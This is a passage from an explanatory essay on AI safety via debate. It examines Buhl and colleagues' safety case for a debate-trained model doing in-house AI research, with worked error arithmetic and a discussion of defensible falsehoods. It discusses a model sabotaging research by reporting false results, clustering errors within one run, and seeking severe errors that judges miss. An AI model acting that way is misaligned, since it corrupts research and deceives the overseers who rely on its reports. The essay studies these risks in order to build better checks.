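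Only a better check can catch the defensible errors that remain after the best kind of complete training. A developer could keep old answers and have a stronger opponent re-examine them later. Suppose the new opponent exposes 30 of 50 such errors. If the judge also wrongly rejects 5% of the 950 true answers, the review will flag about 48 true answers along with the 30 false ones, and someone will have to sort them. A stronger opponent helps with flaws that the old one missed, but it does little about errors that come from the judge's misconceptions unless the developer also replaces the judge. It may not help with arguments whose flaws are too hard for any available model to find.

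The review also has to come before any action that can't be undone, such as an operation on a patient. It can come later for a lemma, because a mathematician can still withdraw one that turns out to be false five years later.

### The safety case by Buhl and colleagues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for a slightly superhuman model that is trained by debate and does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger they consider is that the model sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

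The sketch describes two hypothetical copies of the model. One advises the developers and can't run code. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might do one or two weeks' worth of human work in 12 hours and then send back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The sketch focuses on this second copy and leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

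The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, written ε′.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

"Wrong" here includes sincere mistakes, because the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers.

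This plan supplements the direct answer with debate. The developers put every answer and every action in the datacentre through a debate and regularly retrain the models on the results. These debates mainly keep the training going, so a bad action may already have happened by the time its debate affects the model. The final paper gets a stricter check. A separately trained version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time.

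Repeated debates work well against errors that a debate can expose. If each debate has a 60% chance of exposing a flaw, independently of the others, the flaw has about a 1% chance of surviving five. A flaw that no debate can expose survives any number of them. If each debate also wrongly rejects a sound paper 5% of the time, the paper has a 77% chance of passing five debates and a 36% chance of passing twenty. Further debates eventually reject more sound papers than flawed ones.

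### How much harm the remaining errors can do

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues suppose that successful sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions. They don't know which errors the debates will miss, so they assume that each one does as much damage as possible. The developers then have to show that the system can't make *Z* errors before the next reset.

Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, a run will contain 10 bad actions on average, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. But the average is also 1% if the system takes no bad actions in 29 runs out of 30 and 300 in the other. Defensible errors are particularly likely to cluster like this, because one false belief that the debates never challenge can affect every step that depends on it. So the safety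 case needs a limit on errors in a single run, which a low average doesn't provide.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest a mathematical version of the argument. Let *T* be the number of decisions, *ρ* the most value that any one decision can lose, and *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. The total loss compared with an aligned system then grows no faster than a constant multiple of

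ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

The first term covers the loss while the model adapts to new conditions. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision shrinks as training continues. The second covers errors that remain near equilibrium, and its average doesn't shrink. If *ρ* is 1, *k* is 10 and ε′ is 1%, then, ignoring the constant, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 100 after 10,000 decisions. They are equal after a million decisions, and after 100 million the second is ten times as large. In the long run, most of the loss comes from errors that debate doesn't correct.

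### Where a defensible falsehood breaks the argument

Defensible falsehoods directly threaten the second claim. The sketch names obfuscated arguments and human judges' systematic mistakes as possible sources of these falsehoods. A debater could also give a word different meanings in different parts of the argument, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice.

If the second claim fails, continued training can't support the third, since it uses the same reward, and it may make false answers more common. The first claim wouldn't help either. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the models aren't avoiding strategies that would earn them more reward, which they call an exploration guarantee. They point out that this guarantee is much more useful if the reward is sound. With a flawed reward, a model that explores thoroughly is more likely to find defensible falsehoods.

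A paper can also mislead without containing a false statement. A debate about whether it has any untrue claims would miss a poor choice of emphasis, or many small choices that only do damage together. Debating each action the model takes while preparing the paper should catch some of these problems, but Buhl and colleagues say other methods may be necessary.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Nobody knows how to obtain a reliable exploration guarantee, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with those in older safety-critical industries, argues that alignment safety cases mostly justify a system at the point of deployment and pay too little attention to managing hazards over its whole life. Buhl and colleagues' plan for continued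 training answers part of that criticism. A whole-life plan would also have to cover what to do when a better opponent exposes false results that other researchers have already built on.

### Many small decisions and one irreversible one

The safety case works only in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. Suppose a company uses 10,000 direct answers, 5% of them are false, and each false one costs £10 to put right. The expected loss is £5,000, or 50p per answer. The company can compare that with the cost of running debates and retrain the model when it discovers a pattern of mistakes, so it can tolerate some defensible errors if it eventually notices what they cost.

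When a decision is irreversible, a 5% chance of a false answer is a 5% chance of the full loss, because retraining afterwards doesn't undo it. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, because developers could no longer use continued training to correct the model after mistakes, and a single mistake might cause disaster.

One way they suggest extending the argument is to debate candidate actions before carrying any of them out, so that the system generates many options and drops the ones that lose. This would remove errors that debate can expose before they do harm. But if developers choose the option that does best in debate, they face the same problem as with simulated debates, since the winner may be the most defensible falsehood. They also hope that people make fewer mistakes when judging the most severe errors, so that the errors judges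 miss have little effect. That is plausible for unintended errors, but a system trying to cause harm would look for severe errors that judges tend to miss.

The model can also decline to answer. Discussing questions too hard for human judges, Irving and colleagues write that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Declining does little harm when people can postpone the decision that depends on the answer, but they can't always do so.

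The earlier figures suggest that money for checking a well-trained model is better spent on a different opponent or an independent test than on repeating the debate the model has already learned to win. With the incompletely trained model, a debate before an irreversible decision lowers the chance of acting on a false answer from 15% to 5.6%, and stops the decision one time in ten. After the best kind of complete training, the chance is 5% with or without that debate. A new opponent that exposed 30 of the 50 remaining errors, without rejecting any true answers, would lower it to about 2%.
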